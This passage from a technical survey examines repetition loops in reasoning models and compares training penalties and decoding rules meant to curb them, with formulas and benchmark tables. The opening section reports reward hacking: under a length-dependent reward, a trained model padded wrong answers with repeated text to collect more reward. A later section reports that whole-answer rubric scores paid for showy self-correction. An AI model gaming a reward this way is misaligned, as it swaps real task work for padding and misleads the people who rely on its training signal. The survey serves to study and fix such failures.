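Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, found that a model repeated itself to increase its reward for length. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on long chains of thought from QwQ-32B-Preview, then applied reinforcement learning on 7,500 high-school competition problems. When the only reward was 1 for a correct answer, the chains grew until many exceeded the 16,000-token limit, and accuracy fell.

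To control this growth, they made the reward depend on the length L of the output:

$$R(L) = r_{\text{end}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{end}})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

The reward moves smoothly from $r_{\text{start}}$ for an empty output to $r_{\text{end}}$ near the limit $L_{\max}$. For correct answers it falls from 2 to 1, so the model gets a higher reward by stopping once it has the answer. For wrong answers it rises from −10 to 0, which encourages more thinking about hard problems. An output that hits the limit gets −10. The table lists some values for the limit of 14,336 tokens that Yeo and colleagues used.

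| Length in tokens | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |

This reward made training steadier, but it also pays for useless text. Suppose a model has a probability p of being right and stretches its output from 3,584 to 10,752 tokens without improving its answer. The expected change in reward is

$$-0.71\,p + 7.07\,(1 - p)$$

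which is positive whenever p is below about 91%. The threshold is the same for any two lengths below the limit, because the two curves have the same shape and the one for wrong answers is ten times as steep. Unless the model is nearly certain of its answer, padding pays.

With enough training, the model lengthened its answers to hard questions by repeating itself. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. The repetition was worse when training accuracy was low, as the calculation would predict, and controlling it then required a stronger penalty.

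Models also wrote longer chains when the reward for a correct answer was low compared with the penalty for a wrong one. This is consistent with the expected rewards. A very short answer that earns 2 if right and −10 if wrong has a positive expected reward only if the model is more than about 83% sure. Raising the reward for a correct answer to 10 lowers that threshold to 50%.

A reward for length doesn't always have this effect, since the one that Xin and colleagues used did not increase repetition on average.

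### Charging the repeated tokens

To stop the padding, Yeo and colleagues added a penalty for repeated 40-grams, which are runs of 40 consecutive tokens. When a run matches one that appeared earlier in the output, each token in the later copy receives a reward of −0.05. A token that falls in several repeated runs is penalized only once.

If the model writes a 100-token passage five times in a row, the first 100 tokens receive no penalty and the other 400 receive a penalty of 0.05 each. The total penalty is 20, ten times the largest possible reward for a correct answer.

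How far this cost spreads depends on the training method. Yeo and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the reward still to come and uses that prediction as the baseline. They gave the two kinds of reward separate discount factors:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \left( \gamma_c^{\,l}\, r^{\,c}_{t+l} + \gamma_p^{\,l}\, r^{\,p}_{t+l} \right) - V_t$$

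Here $\hat A_t$ determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of token *t*, $r^c$ is the length-dependent reward for the answer, $r^p$ is the repetition penalty and $V_t$ is the predicted value. If γ is 1, all later rewards and penalties count in full toward $\hat A_t$. If γ is 0.99, a reward or penalty 100 tokens later counts for 37% of its full value, and one 500 tokens later counts for less than 1%.

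In the example with five copies, a repetition discount of 1 gives every token before the loop the full 20-point penalty, even if the reasoning was sound. With a discount of 0.99, the penalty is about 4.9 points for the token just before the loop and about 0.03 for a token 500 places earlier, so it falls mainly on the text that led into the loop.

The reward for the answer, by contrast, needs little or no discounting, because an early insight may lead to the right answer thousands of tokens later. With a discount factor of 0.999 per token, a step 5,000 tokens before the end receives less than 1% of that reward. The table shows accuracy for several combinations of discount factors on two sets of mathematics problems, questions about theorems in mathematics and science (TheoremQA), and a broad set of exam questions (MMLU-Pro).

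| Discount for the answer | Discount for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before reinforcement learning | | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

Discounting the answer's reward clearly hurt the model, which switched approaches more often and gave up on each one quickly. The evidence for applying the repetition penalty locally is weaker. A discount factor of 0.999 for the penalty beat no discount on three of the four tests, by at most 2.3 points, while a factor of 0.99 did worse than no discount on three of them.

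Yeo and colleagues also report that penalizing the repeated tokens themselves worked better than applying a single penalty at the end of the output, presumably because the model could learn where it had gone wrong. Lagutin and colleagues found the reverse when they rewarded GPT-2 for avoiding repetition. The length of the texts may explain the difference. In a 10,000-token chain of thought, a single penalty for a 400-token loop also lowers the probability of the 9,600 tokens outside it.

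In the main test, Yeo and colleagues trained the Llama model twice with the length-dependent reward, once with the repetition penalty and once without. The model trained with the penalty did better on the benchmarks and wrote shorter chains. They ran each version only once, so some of the difference could be luck. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, collapsed when rewarded only for correct answers. With the length-dependent reward and the penalty together, its average accuracy rose from 47.3% to 49.7%, but we can't tell how much of that gain came from the penalty.

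### One deduction for the whole answer

A simpler penalty needs no record of where the repetition occurred. It is the repetition score for the whole answer, multiplied by a negative weight. Its effect on reasoning depends heavily on the length of the n-grams. Consider two lines from a solution, with spaces between the tokens:

x ^ 2 − 5 x + 6 = 0 .
so x ^ 2 − 5 x + 6 = ( x − 2 ) ( x − 3 ) .

The lines contain 30 trigrams, of which 22 are distinct, so the score is 0.27. The repetition is necessary because the second line has to restate the expression it factors. A 40-gram test would find no repetition.

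The repetition penalty in *MiroMind-M1* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a project to train open mathematics models, measures only loops. It subtracts the share of the output that lies inside a repeating loop. If a 10,000-token output loops until it runs out of room, the penalty is 0.8 when the loop starts at token 2,000 and 0.1 when it starts at token 9,000.

A looping output that never reaches an answer already scores zero, so the penalty ranks it below other failures. Suppose that four of eight answers are correct and score 1, three are wrong and score 0, and the last is a loop. Without the penalty, GRPO gives every failure an advantage of −1. If the loop loses a further 0.8, its advantage becomes about −1.9, while that of the ordinary wrong answers becomes about −0.6. Training then discourages the loop three times as strongly as an ordinary wrong answer. A correct answer can lose at most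 1 point, so it never ranks below a wrong one.

Li and colleagues added the repetition penalty because they had dropped the KL penalty to encourage longer reasoning, and without it the model could drift into a narrow set of repetitive outputs. Training their 7-billion-parameter model was steadier with the repetition penalty than without it. Steadier training is useful to a developer, but a measured drop in looping would be a stronger result.

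### A trigram penalty that lowered accuracy

Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025), in *HAPO*, tested a whole-answer penalty on a model that they were already training to be brief. Their method, History-Aware Policy Optimization, records the length *h* of the shortest correct answer found so far for each problem. A new answer of length L is then compared with that record using

$$f = \cos\left( \min\left( \frac{\pi L}{2h},\, \pi \right) \right)$$

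which is positive for answers shorter than the record and negative for longer ones. A correct answer earns 1 + f, but never less than 0.3. A wrong answer earns nothing if it is shorter than the record and a negative reward if it is longer. Any correct answer therefore beats any wrong one.

In one experiment, they also subtracted the share of tokens in repeated trigrams, with a weight of 1. The table shows the effect on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the small distilled model that looped most in the tests by Pipis and colleagues. Each cell gives accuracy, then average length in tokens.

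| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.65%, 2,066 | 79.15%, 6,449 | 29.38%, 14,615 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 84.40%, 1,381 | 82.15%, 4,939 | 31.15%, 10,701 |
| HAPO | 79.08%, 661 | 81.05%, 2,978 | 26.56%, 8,171 |
| HAPO with the trigram penalty | 73.57%, 404 | 73.05%, 2,782 | 17.71%, 6,996 |

Adding the penalty lowered accuracy by 5.5, 8.0 and 8.9 percentage points. On AIME, the number of correct answers fell by a third. Shorter reasoning can't fully explain these drops, because on MATH500 the reasoning was only 7% shorter.

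Huang and colleagues suspect that the penalty was too strong, and suggest longer n-grams and a smaller weight. The reward formula supports this. In the factoring example, 12 of the 32 tokens belong to a repeated copy, or 24 if the first copies count too, so a solution written like this would lose between 0.38 and 0.75. If it was also much longer than the record, it would have earned only 0.3 before the deduction. It could then score lower than a short wrong answer, which was impossible without the penalty.

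A smaller weight would restore that guarantee but might not solve another problem. The experiments sampled only two answers per question, and if their rewards differ at all, GRPO gives them opposite advantages of a fixed size. When both answers are wrong and shorter than the record, HAPO alone gives both a reward of zero, and the model learns nothing from them. With any trigram penalty, the answer with slightly fewer repeats is reinforced as strongly as a correct answer paired with a wrong one. Such pairs are most common on hard problems, which may be why performance suffered most on AIME.

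### Repetition that does useful work

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft ran into a related issue with *rStar2-Agent*, a model that solves mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. They generated 32 attempts at each problem and trained on 16 of them. They chose wrong attempts at random, but among the correct ones they favored those with few coding errors. They also tried choosing correct attempts less often if an n-gram test found repetition.

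This lowered the model's scores and had a bad effect on the length of its answers. When the researchers read the attempts the test had flagged, they found many of the repeats hard to tell apart from good reasoning. For example, the model might run nearly the same code twice with different inputs to check a result. Checking for longer n-grams would not fully solve this, since two such programs can easily share more than 40 tokens in a row.

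The test applied only to correct attempts, where repetition had not prevented a solution. It was therefore likely to catch useful checks and miss the loops that keep a model from answering. Shang and colleagues give no figures for this experiment, so the size of the harm is unknown.

Shang and colleagues discouraged repetition without having to detect it, by treating outputs that hit the length limit as failures. Some developers instead drop these outputs from training, because a good but long solution might otherwise count as a failure. When Shang and colleagues tried this, more outputs ran over the limit, possibly because many of them were repetitive and the model no longer received any signal against them. They went back to treating these outputs as failures. In the first stage of training, with a limit of 8,000 tokens, the share of outputs that hit the limit rose above 10% several times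 and then came down as the model adjusted.

The finished model had 14 billion parameters and used no n-gram penalty. It solved 80.6% of AIME 2024 problems using an average of 9,340 tokens, compared with 79.5% and 11,868 tokens for QwQ-32B. A model can therefore perform well without a penalty, at least if it can check its work by running code.

Penalizing length before the limit is a less precise way to reduce repetition. Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, used such a penalty to train a medical model with 32 billion parameters. Its average output fell from about 1,428 tokens to 245, then rose to 465. The size of the drop suggests that the penalty cut ordinary reasoning along with any repetition.

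### Rewarding individual steps

Developers can remove the incentive to repeat instead of penalizing repetition. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* argues that a rubric score for a whole answer encourages endless self-correction, because visible checking raises the score whether or not it improves the answer. Such a score also gives good and bad steps the same credit. In a sample of 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, 18.2% of the steps in correct solutions were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in incorrect solutions were right.

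The proposed method has the model number its steps. A language-model judge checks each item on a problem-specific rubric and names the step to which it applies. Items can reward sound reasoning, penalize a known error or reward an unusually good idea, and each category has a fixed budget, so more checking can't raise the total indefinitely. The push on a token in step *k* is

$$\hat A_t = \frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma_r} + \bar d_k$$

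The first term compares the reward for the final answer, which includes a small bonus for correct formatting, with the rewards for other answers to the same problem. The second compares the rubric score for step *k* with the scores for the same step in those other answers. Training can therefore make a weak step less likely even when it is part of a correct solution.

The table compares the two kinds of rubric reward on AIME 2025, with 32 answers to each of the 30 problems.

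| Model | Answers that looped | Accuracy when looping | Accuracy otherwise | Self-correction phrases per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8% | 25.9% | 16.1% | 0.9 |
| Trained with whole-answer rubric scores | 48.1% | 24.2% | 53.4% | 25.4 |
| Trained with step scores | 26.5% | 42.5% | 52.8% | 14.8 |

Step scores nearly halved the loop rate compared with whole-answer scores. The two trained models were about equally accurate when they didn't loop, so the advantage of step scores on this exam is linked to the looping answers, which were fewer and more often correct with step scores. Loops may not have caused the errors, since harder problems tend to produce both loops and errors.

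The paper's broad definition of a loop also complicates the comparison. Before training, the answers that counted as loops were more accurate than the rest, so many must have been harmless, or even useful second attempts. Loop rates might also have been higher under ordinary sampling, because the researchers generated all answers with a decoding penalty on tokens that had already appeared.

It is unclear which part of the method reduced the looping. Merging the rubric and answer rewards instead of normalizing them separately lowered average accuracy over six benchmarks only from 72.53% to 72.06%, so the separation contributed little to accuracy, although the paper credits it with removing the incentive to loop. On the hardest fifth of a set of olympiad problems, the model trained with step scores was 13.4 points more accurate than the one trained with whole-answer scores and wrote an average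 of 3,645 tokens instead of 5,933.

### When does a penalty help?

A repetition penalty can help most when the rest of the reward favors length. Under the reward used by Yeo and colleagues, 7,168 tokens of padding could raise the reward for a wrong answer by 7.07 points. If that padding consisted of repeated 40-grams, the penalty would subtract 358 points, far more than the padding added. HAPO already rewarded brevity, so there was no such incentive to remove, and much of the penalty probably fell on ordinary restatement.

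The two experiments also differed in n-gram length, training algorithm and how they penalized repetition, so it's unclear from them which difference mattered most. Repeating the HAPO experiment with 40-grams and no other change would be an easy way to test whether the trigrams were the problem.

Even a well-designed penalty does not teach the model the step it was missing. In the simplified example by Pipis and colleagues, a penalty that removed the option of going back would leave the student model with five ways forward that it can't tell apart. It would stop looping, but it would choose the right way forward only 20% of the time. This is still useful during training, because a guess ends in an answer, and the reward for correct answers can then reinforce the correct guesses.

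## What can be fixed at decoding time, and at what cost?

A decoding rule can stop a trained model from repeating itself without further training. Developers can set the rule separately for each task and turn it off where it does harm, which they can't do with a penalty that was part of the training reward. But the rule doesn't change the model's underlying probabilities, so it has to intervene every time the model is about to repeat something.

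### Blocking repeated trigrams

The strictest common rule is trigram blocking. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, noticed that human summaries of news articles almost never contain the same trigram twice, so they made it impossible for their summarizer to write one that did:

$$p(y_t) = 0 \quad \text{if } (y_{t-2},\, y_{t-1},\, y_t) \text{ already occurs in } y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$$

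Trigram blocking prevents a decoder from generating any three-token sequence that is already in its output. After "we had a great time . we had", for example, the next token can't be "a", because that would repeat "we had a". According to *Discriminative Adversarial Search for Abstractive Summarization* (2020), the best summarizers all used this rule by 2020, and more than 99% of trigrams in human summaries are distinct.

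A news summary of about 50 tokens seldom needs the same trigram twice, but longer texts do. If no trigram could repeat, an article could mention New York City only once, and a solution could not restate x² − 5x + 6 in order to factor it. Like the trigram count, this rule also misses repetition that is paraphrased.

Blocking repeated trigrams does not guarantee that the text makes sense. When Paulus and colleagues trained their summarizer with reinforcement learning alone, it got the highest scores on ROUGE, an overlap metric for summaries, but human raters gave its summaries 4.18 out of 10 for readability, compared with 6.76 for the likelihood-trained version. One summary trailed off into "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. .", which is nonsense even though it repeats no trigram.

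### Separating decoding from training

Paragraphs that describe photos provide the clearest test of how a decoding penalty and reinforcement learning work together. Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues, whose model described a skateboarder's clothes seven times, used a softer form of trigram blocking. Before each word, they changed the model's score $o_w$ for every candidate word *w* to

$$o_w - \alpha\, k_w$$

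where $k_w$ is the number of times the trigram that *w* would complete has already appeared. The scores are logits, which the model turns into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. With α = 2, the first repeat of a trigram therefore divides the word's odds by e², or about 7.4, and the second divides them by about 55.

They applied the penalty both when greedily decoding the final paragraphs and when greedily decoding the baseline paragraph for self-critical training (SCST), which used a reward based on CIDEr. The table shows the results, with the number of repeated trigrams per paragraph where they report it.

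| Training | Penalty | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | Repeated trigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | no | 12.89 | 6.89 | 25.9 |
| Likelihood only | yes | 22.68 | 8.70 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, then SCST | no | 13.77 | 5.88 | not reported |
| Likelihood, then SCST | yes | 30.63 | 10.58 | 3.70 |

The penalty alone raised CIDEr by 9.8 points, enough to beat the previous best system, which scored 16.87. Reinforcement learning alone raised it by only 0.9 and lowered BLEU-4. Together they added 17.7 points, about 7 more than the sum of their separate effects.

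Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues attribute plain SCST's poor result to its repetitive baseline. Suppose the greedy paragraph, which serves as the baseline, makes the same statement seven times and scores 10, while a sampled paragraph makes it three times and scores 12 (the numbers are invented). Because the sample beats the baseline, training reinforces it, including its repetition. If a repetition penalty raises the greedy paragraph's score to 20, the same sample scores 8 points below the baseline, and training makes that sample less likely.

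These errors would cancel out over enough samples, but training uses only a few per photo. If nearly all of those samples score above the baseline, the update mostly raises the probability of tokens that are already likely, as in the constant-reward experiment by Choshen and colleagues.

The experiment didn't include a model trained with plain SCST and decoded with the penalty, so we can't tell how much of the extra 7 points came from the better baseline. Some of those points may have come from plain SCST improvements that were hidden until the penalty removed the repetition.

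With likelihood training, the penalty reduced repetition almost to the human level of 0.62 repeated trigrams. Adding reinforcement learning brought some repeats back, but it also raised the number of distinct trigrams a paragraph shared with the human one from 2.97 to 3.49. Reinforcement learning may have made the model more confident, so that a fixed penalty changed its choice less often.

A moderate penalty worked slightly better than a complete block. On the validation photos, CIDEr was 13.6 without a penalty, 28.9 with α = 1, 31.4 with α = 2 and 30.6 with α = 10, which in practice blocks every repeat. Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues explain that a moderate penalty still lets the model repeat a phrase when it has no likely alternative. With α = 2, for instance, "on the side of the road" can appear twice if each word is far more probable than its competitors. But the advantage over blocking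 is small, and α = 4 scored 30.1, lower than both α = 2 and α = 10, so some of these differences are probably noise.

The penalty cannot improve the model's understanding of a photo. In one example, the penalized model stopped repeating itself, but its description was still poor because it had not recognized that the photo was black and white.

### Medical reports that have to sound alike

Radiology reports are a harder case, because they run to many sentences and most of those sentences say in standard wording that something is normal. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid Reinforced Medical Report Generation with M-Linear Attention and Repetition Penalty*, adapted the trigram penalty for a system that writes reports from chest X-rays. As in the photo experiment, they used it in the greedy search during SCST. They worried that the best α would differ between datasets, so they replaced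 it with a fixed formula. The log-probability of a word that would complete a repeated trigram falls by

$$1 - e^{-n_w}$$

where $n_w$ counts the earlier occurrences. The deduction is 0.63 for the first repeat and 0.86 for the second, and it never exceeds 1. It can therefore divide a word's odds by at most 2.7, whereas the photo penalty with α = 2 divides them by 7.4 at the first repeat alone.

The gains were also much smaller. Xu and colleagues tested the penalty on two datasets with two versions of the model. CIDEr rose in all four comparisons, by 3% to 6%, while BLEU-1, which counts matching single words, fell in three. They did not report how much repetition remained or whether the reports became more medically accurate, so the evidence that the penalty helped is modest. Still, a gentle penalty suits this kind of text, because a strict block would stop a report from using "within normal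 limits" for both the heart and the lungs.

In one pair of reports, the system without the penalty twice mentioned something "of the left lung", with a placeholder where the name of the finding should have been. With the penalty, it wrote this only once, but the placeholder was still there.

### Penalties on single tokens

Most software for running language models offers simpler penalties, which apply to individual tokens instead of trigrams. The best known comes from *CTRL* (2019), a paper on a language model of the same name. The paper gives the example of asking for the capital of Australia. A good model gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Sydney and Melbourne, so sampling will sometimes produce a wrong answer. Greedy decoding avoids that error but tends to loop. *CTRL* therefore proposes decoding almost greedily and dividing the score of every token already used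 by a number θ, with θ ≈ 1.2 working well.

Dividing a negative score by 1.2 moves it closer to zero, which makes the token more likely. Software therefore treats the two cases differently:

$$z' = \begin{cases} z/\theta & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ z\,\theta & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

Frequency and presence penalties subtract from the score instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the form used in OpenAI's programming interface as

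$$z' = z - a \cdot \text{count} - b \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{count} > 0]$$

where *count* is the number of times the token has appeared, *a* is the frequency penalty and *b* is the presence penalty. The table shows how much three typical settings take off the score of a token that starts at 20.

| Penalty | After 1 use | After 10 uses | After 100 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition penalty, θ = 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
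| Presence penalty, b = 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Frequency penalty, a = 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 30 |

A presence penalty of 1.5 divides a token's odds by about 4.5, however often the token has appeared. If a loop has raised the next token's probability to 0.999, the token is still more than 200 times as likely as everything else combined after the penalty. The frequency penalty grows each time a token repeats, so it eventually breaks any loop, but by then it has also made commas and the word "the" almost impossible to use.

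Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, tested frequency and repetition penalties on two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a distilled 14-billion-parameter model. The models answered contest mathematics and graduate-level science questions, with a limit of 24,000 tokens. With a frequency penalty of 0.3 and greedy decoding, QwQ-32B repeated one token until the penalty ruled it out, then picked another and repeated that. The repetition penalty worked better, but up to about 4% of outputs still looped at low temperatures.

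### What the penalties do to code

A program that outputs JSON, a common format for structured data, has to reuse the same quotation marks, commas and braces. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of these required tokens. In *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, Hollows (2026) measured the effect by having Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write JSON objects to match 200 real specifications. Without a penalty, 97% of the outputs were valid. With a penalty of θ = 1.1, the default in the popular program Ollama, 95.5% were valid, and at θ = 1.3 only 23% were.

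A short calculation explains the collapse. Suppose the correct next token has a positive score *z* and leads an unused competitor by *g*. With greedy decoding, the penalty makes the model choose the competitor if

$$g < z\left(1 - \frac{1}{\theta}\right)$$

The highest score at each step in this model is typically about 25. At θ = 1.1, the correct brace has to outscore its competitor by about 2.3, which means it must be roughly 10 times as probable. At θ = 1.3, the gap has to be about 5.8, or more than 300 times the probability. Each object contains many such tokens, and one wrong choice can make the object invalid.

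A mild penalty can also make a model worse at writing ordinary programs. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the same model solved 59% without a penalty and 47% at θ = 1.1.

The repetition penalty is also flawed because its strength depends on the overall level of a model's scores, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but it can change the penalty's effect. If a used token scores 2 and an unused one scores 1, a penalty of θ = 1.3 lowers the used token to 1.54, which is still the higher score. After adding 10 to both, the same penalty lowers the used token from 12 to 9.2, below the unused token's 11. When Hollows shifted the scores of five models up or down by 5, between 58% and 96% of the greedy tokens differed between the two versions, mostly because an early difference changed the text that followed. Score levels vary widely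 between models, so θ = 1.3 can be mild for one and severe for another.

Subtracting a fixed amount avoids this flaw, as does converting the scores to log-probabilities before applying θ. With the second fix, 97% of the JSON outputs were valid at θ = 1.3, but the penalty suppressed less repetition. When Hollows adjusted the settings so that the original and corrected penalties suppressed equal amounts of repetition in the code, the model solved about the same number of programming problems with each. The damage to code therefore seems to come largely from suppressing repetition, which any formula for the penalty would do.

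### Penalizing long matches

Ginart and colleagues propose a more selective rule based on file compression. A compression program saves space by replacing a passage with a pointer to an earlier copy, so a token that continues an old passage takes very little extra space. Their penalty treats this saving as a sign of redundancy. It adds α times the following amount to each token's score:

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} \log_2 |A| & \text{if the token is not in the recent text} \\ \log_2 \delta & \text{if it is, } \delta \text{ tokens back, but continues no match} \\ \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{d-l-1}{l\,d}\right) - 1 & \text{if it extends a match} \end{cases}$$

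Here |A| is the vocabulary size, *l* is the length of the matching passage and *d* is how far back it lies. Ginart and colleagues set α to 0.15 and searched for matches in a window of 512 tokens. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, Δ is 17 for a new token and about −1 for one that extends a long match. The penalty on a word fades when the word hasn't appeared for a while, whereas standard penalties never fade if they cover the whole text.

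With this rule, both reasoning models could use greedy decoding with almost no loops and no loss of accuracy. The extra computation slowed generation by 0.55% or less. Ginart and colleagues used GPT-4o and a search for exact text repeated at least 20 times to detect loops, a method that could miss paraphrased loops.

The rule probably works by steering the model away before a loop takes hold. At these settings, the largest possible gap between a new token and a repeated one is 0.15 × 18, or 2.7, which changes the odds by a factor of 15. A repeated token with a probability of 0.999 would still be the most likely choice. The rule would also work against a user who wants repetition, such as one who asks for the letter "a" 100 times, an example given by Ginart and colleagues.

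### Settings recommended for reasoning models

Developers of open reasoning models mostly rely on sampling to prevent loops. A common method is Holtzman and colleagues' nucleus sampling, the cutoff on improbable tokens described earlier. It keeps the smallest number *k* of top tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold,

$$p_{(1)} + p_{(2)} + \dots + p_{(k)} > p_{\text{top}}$$

and draws one of them at random. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a threshold of 0.8, it keeps the first two tokens and rescales them to 0.67 and 0.33. The random draw leaves some chance of escaping a repetitive path.

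Ginart and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1 and QwQ generally need a temperature of at least 0.5 to 0.7. NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct* recommends a temperature of 0.6 and a nucleus threshold of 0.95 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, and warns that greedy decoding can cause "endless repetitions". Qwen's documentation for a later version suggests a presence penalty between 0 and 2 if the output is repetitive. AlphaNeural's *Qwen3 8B GGUF*, which reproduces Qwen's advice, gives a value of 1.5 for quantized models, which store weights at lower precision to save memory.

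According to the Qwen3 instructions hosted by AlphaNeural, a higher presence penalty can occasionally make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse. The mixing may happen because, once a model has used the English word for something, the penalty applies to that word but not to a Chinese equivalent that hasn't appeared yet.

Developers still recommend a presence penalty for newer models. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, PhilippeEiffel quotes the model card for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For reasoning tasks without extended thinking, the card recommends a presence penalty of 1.5 and a repetition penalty of 1.0, which has no effect. PhilippeEiffel also points out that another part of the card gives different sampling thresholds for the same use.

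Some users still find the Qwen models repetitive. One user in the NVIDIA forum thread *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed* describes the model rewriting a finished file several times and making the same tool call dozens of times. A temperature of 0.4 with a repetition penalty of 1.1 seemed to help until the context reached about 30,000 tokens. Another user, in a Hugging Face thread titled *repetition*, reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B reused phrases from message to message in role-play, even with the recommended presence penalty. We can't tell from these reports how common the problem is, but they are consistent with how a presence penalty works. A setting of 1.5 subtracts the same amount from a token's score however often the token has appeared, which has little effect when the model strongly favors repeating it.

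Raising the temperature doesn't eliminate loops. On LoopBench, Duan and colleagues found that loops of digits persisted even at a temperature of 1. A higher temperature also doesn't correct the learning errors that cause many loops, as Pipis and colleagues showed in experiments with mazes.

### Stopping the reasoning early

Another approach is to let the model repeat itself but cut the reasoning short. In the general method, described in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a program inserts the marker that closes the reasoning early, and the model answers from what it has written so far. Choosing when to insert the marker is difficult because the program has to distinguish a model that is stuck from one that is still making progress.

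PUMA, a system described in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), detects reasoning steps that closely resemble recent ones in meaning. When it finds one, it has the model produce a trial answer, and it stops the reasoning only if that answer is stable and the model is confident in it. The trial answer protects against stopping too soon, because a step that checks earlier work may look redundant. If the model keeps producing redundant steps late in its reasoning without passing this test, a fallback called the Loop Breaker takes over.

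Stopping a model early can save time and also produce a correct answer that would otherwise be lost. In an example from *LYNX* (2025), a model got stuck in a loop on a mathematics problem and generated more than 16,000 tokens without answering. The LYNX program estimated at intervals whether the model was ready to answer, stopped it at the 24th check, and got the correct answer after 2,543 tokens. In another example, stopping kept the model from abandoning a correct answer. These are selected cases, and they depend on the model having already found the answer, because otherwise stopping ends the loop but yields only a guess.

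Duan and colleagues tried to predict loops before they begin. They found that a model often goes around in circles in different words before it starts repeating itself exactly. A simple classifier reads the model's internal activations and gives each sentence *i* a score $x_i$, which is high if the activations resemble those in a loop. The program then keeps a running total,

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

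where *r* is the average score in normal reasoning. One suspicious sentence barely matters, but a series of them drives the total up. The program raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

Across eight models, this method predicted 64% to 76% of the loops of statements, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the exact repetition began. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of the answers that did not loop. That would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where loops are rarer than in the test. If 5% of answers loop, and the program catches 74% of them with a false-alarm rate of 24%, the share of alarms that are correct is

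$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.74}{0.05 \times 0.74 + 0.95 \times 0.24} \approx 14\%$$

Ending the reasoning at every alarm would therefore interrupt about six sound answers for each loop it prevented. The alarm would be more useful if it triggered a step that takes little compute and can be undone, such as a trial answer like PUMA's. Duan and colleagues tested only the prediction, so it is unknown whether acting on it would improve the answers.

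### Suppressing stock phrases

Stock phrases rarely repeat within one output, so suppressing them during decoding requires a list of phrases to block. *Antislop* builds one by comparing a model's stories with human writing. In stories by Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human text.

Simply banning tokens does too much damage. If the model writes "catatonic" as "cat" followed by "atonic", banning the first token also removes every other word that starts with it. The Antislop sampler instead waits until the whole phrase has appeared, goes back to where it began, and reduces the probability of its first token:

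$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

The sampler then draws again. The setting *s* runs from 0, which allows the phrase, to 1, which in effect forbids it. Values in between allow a listed word when the alternatives are much less probable. Suppose the user asks for an essay on tapestries, and "tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 while the next candidate, "mural", has 0.0005. With *s* = 0.2, the probability of "tapestry" falls to 0.0099. The sampler considers only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the most probable one, which excludes "mural", so the model still writes "tapestry".

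In tests with lists of up to 8,000 phrases, the sampler removed every listed phrase from Gemma's stories without lowering GPT-5's quality rating of the stories. Banning tokens from the longest list reduced that rating from about 68 to 28 out of 100. The sampler can also match sentence patterns, and it removed "it's not X, it's Y" from the output of a small Qwen3 model.

Backtracking slows the sampler down. It produced text 69% more slowly than normal with 1,000 phrases on the list and 96% more slowly with 8,000, although few applications would need a list that long. A developer can avoid the delay by training the model on the sampler's corrections, but this suppresses the phrases less effectively. Gemma models trained this way used the listed phrases 83% to 92% less often.

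The success rates cover only the phrases on the list, and *Antislop* cites earlier work in which models responded to bans by producing altered spellings or related words. A model banned from writing "voice barely above a whisper" can still write that someone spoke almost too softly to hear, which is the same cliché in different words.
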